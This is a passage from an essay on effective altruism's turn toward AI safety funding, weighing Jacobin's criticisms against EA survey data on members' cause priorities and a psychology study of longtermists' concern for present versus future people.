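80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organization, has been the most open about changing its focus. It was known early on for suggesting that people take well-paid jobs and give away much of the money. According to Gleiberman, AI and other existential risks have consistently topped its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016, and by 2022 its recommended careers centered on AI, biosecurity, forecasting and building the movement. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to advanced AI go safely, while keeping its older material on other problems online.

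A student who asks 80,000 Hours for advice today can easily find out what its leaders consider most important, which answers much of the complaint about candor. The change does not answer the complaint that the movement neglects the poor, since fewer of the people 80,000 Hours advises will presumably work on poverty.

Jacobin objects that money for AI safety mostly supports the movement's own members, through a "dizzying number" of conferences, think tanks and fellowships. It also argues that AI safety fails two of Coefficient Giving's own tests for a good cause: whether money can make progress on the problem, and whether the problem is neglected. Nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and Anthropic, a safety-focused AI company, has just gone public, valued at about $1.5 trillion.

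The complaint that effective altruists fund their own members is partly unfair, because malaria charities pay their staff too, and the work should be judged by whether it helps anyone else. But that is much easier to check for bed nets than for AI safety research, where the people best able to judge a project often belong to the same small community as the people who run it. Funders therefore have good reason to seek outside criticism.

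Anthropic's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn and is a poor measure of spending on safety. But Jacobin is right that AI safety is less neglected than it was. Greaves and MacAskill estimated the effect of $1 billion when spending was far lower, and Coefficient Giving now expects to commit that much in a single year. A donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety today needs to know what the next billion will achieve, which is probably less than Greaves and MacAskill estimated.

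The lack of a technical plan is a weaker objection, since research may be the only way to find one. A more serious worry is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. If that research speeds up the development of dangerous systems, funding it might harm both present and future people.

Far more money could soon come from people who have become rich by building AI. By Jacobin's figure, 1% of Anthropic is worth $15 billion, about fifteen times what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) that the company's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Moore notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student. Some of the other people now becoming wealthy have given to GiveWell for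 years, and some are working with groups like Coefficient Giving on donations to causes such as animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety.

Moore cautions that nobody knows when this money will arrive, or how far the donors will follow effective altruist principles. It is also unknown how much of it will reach the poor. People who have spent their careers on AI may well think AI is the most important cause, and those who still own shares will have a financial interest in which kinds of safety work succeed.

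### What members would fund

The grants mostly reflect the judgment of a few large funders, and ordinary members might choose differently. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports the views of about 1,850 effective altruists. Around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. The averages below compare those who described themselves as highly or considerably engaged with effective altruism with all other respondents.

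| Share of resources for | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 45.8% | 29.6% |

Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or any other factor that Pedersen and Moss examined. This is consistent with Gleiberman's claim that people hear more about AI as they become more involved. But the survey cannot show that involvement changes anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI may get more involved because the movement offers them more to do, while people who care most about poverty may leave. Gleiberman observes that many of those who resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018.

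Highly engaged effective altruists would put more than half of the movement's resources into near-term causes. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that they would give 26.1% to farm animals and other animals in need now, in addition to the 29.6% for people. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, spent about 45% of its 2025 budget on global health and animals, so it leans further toward catastrophic risks than even the most engaged members say they would.

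Most effective altruists do not clearly accept strong longtermism. Pedersen and Moss asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration when doing good. The average answer was neutral, but respondents were split between agreeing and disagreeing. Agreement had fallen very slightly since 2022, while support for work on AI had risen.

Many people who want to spend money on AI safety may therefore be thinking of their own lifetimes. A commenter on the survey asked why AI counts as a longtermist cause when so many effective altruists expect trouble within ten years. Coefficient Giving attributes its sudden increase in spending to the prospect of transformative AI within the next few years. But Pedersen and Moss found that people who put the long-term future first also tended to give AI a higher priority. Both motives probably influence donors, and a grant for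 AI safety doesn't show which one the donor had.

### Concern for present and future people

Longtermists might still care less than other people about those alive today. Three psychologists published research in 2024 that tested this on 4,032 people, in five new studies and a reanalysis of an older one. They recruited participants for the new studies through an online platform that pays people to answer questions.

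Participants first rated their agreement with seven longtermist statements, from 0 to 100, for periods between a thousand and a million years from now. The psychologists classed someone as a longtermist if they scored at least 75 for the nearest period and no lower for the later ones. In the final study, 160 of 769 people qualified. Participants also sorted people, animals and other things into four circles, numbered from 0 (outside moral concern) to 3 (the innermost circle).

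The table shows how much higher longtermists scored than everyone else, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person.

| Study | Participants | Concern for the present | Concern for the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 0.38 | 0.36 (in 100 years) to 0.85 (in 100,000 years) |
| 2 | 682 | 0.31 | 0.43 (in 100 years) to 0.73 (in 10,000 years) |
| 4 | 770 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
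| All six combined | 4,032 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The first part of Study 3, with 531 people, found no significant difference between longtermists and non-longtermists in concern for the present, but the second part, with 1,166, did. If scores follow a bell curve, the combined results mean that about 64% of longtermists showed more concern for the present than the average non-longtermist, and about 78% showed more concern for the future.

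The difference in concern for the present is modest but fairly consistent. In Study 1, longtermists also gave more moral weight to present outsiders, such as people of other religions or nationalities, though even longtermists ranked future people below those outsiders. In Study 4, the differences remained after the psychologists controlled for how patient and forward-looking participants were in general.

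This is good evidence against the idea that people drawn to longtermism are unusually cold toward the living. It is weaker evidence about the movement, because the participants were members of the public who agreed with some general statements. Probably few of them had chosen a career or given away a tenth of their income for longtermist reasons. Their descriptions of their own attitudes may also be biased, since people like to appear caring.

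The larger problem with such a scale is that a participant can put a child with malaria and a person born in 100,000 years in the same inner circle without taking anything from either. The psychologists acknowledge that they never asked anyone to choose between the two, and that longtermists might put the future first if they had to.

Equal concern is also exactly what the longtermist argument starts from, so high scores for both groups are compatible with everything the critics fear.

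Pedersen and Moss came closer to testing this when they asked people to divide a budget, because money for AI safety could not also go to the poor. But their respondents were dividing the movement's money and weren't told how many lives each option would save. A better study would give people real money to split between malaria nets and a project that slightly lowers a risk to future generations. The researchers could then raise the number of future people from a million to a trillion and see how the share for nets changed. If it shrank toward zero, those participants would be putting the number of future people ahead of the needs of people alive today, however warmly they had rated people alive today.
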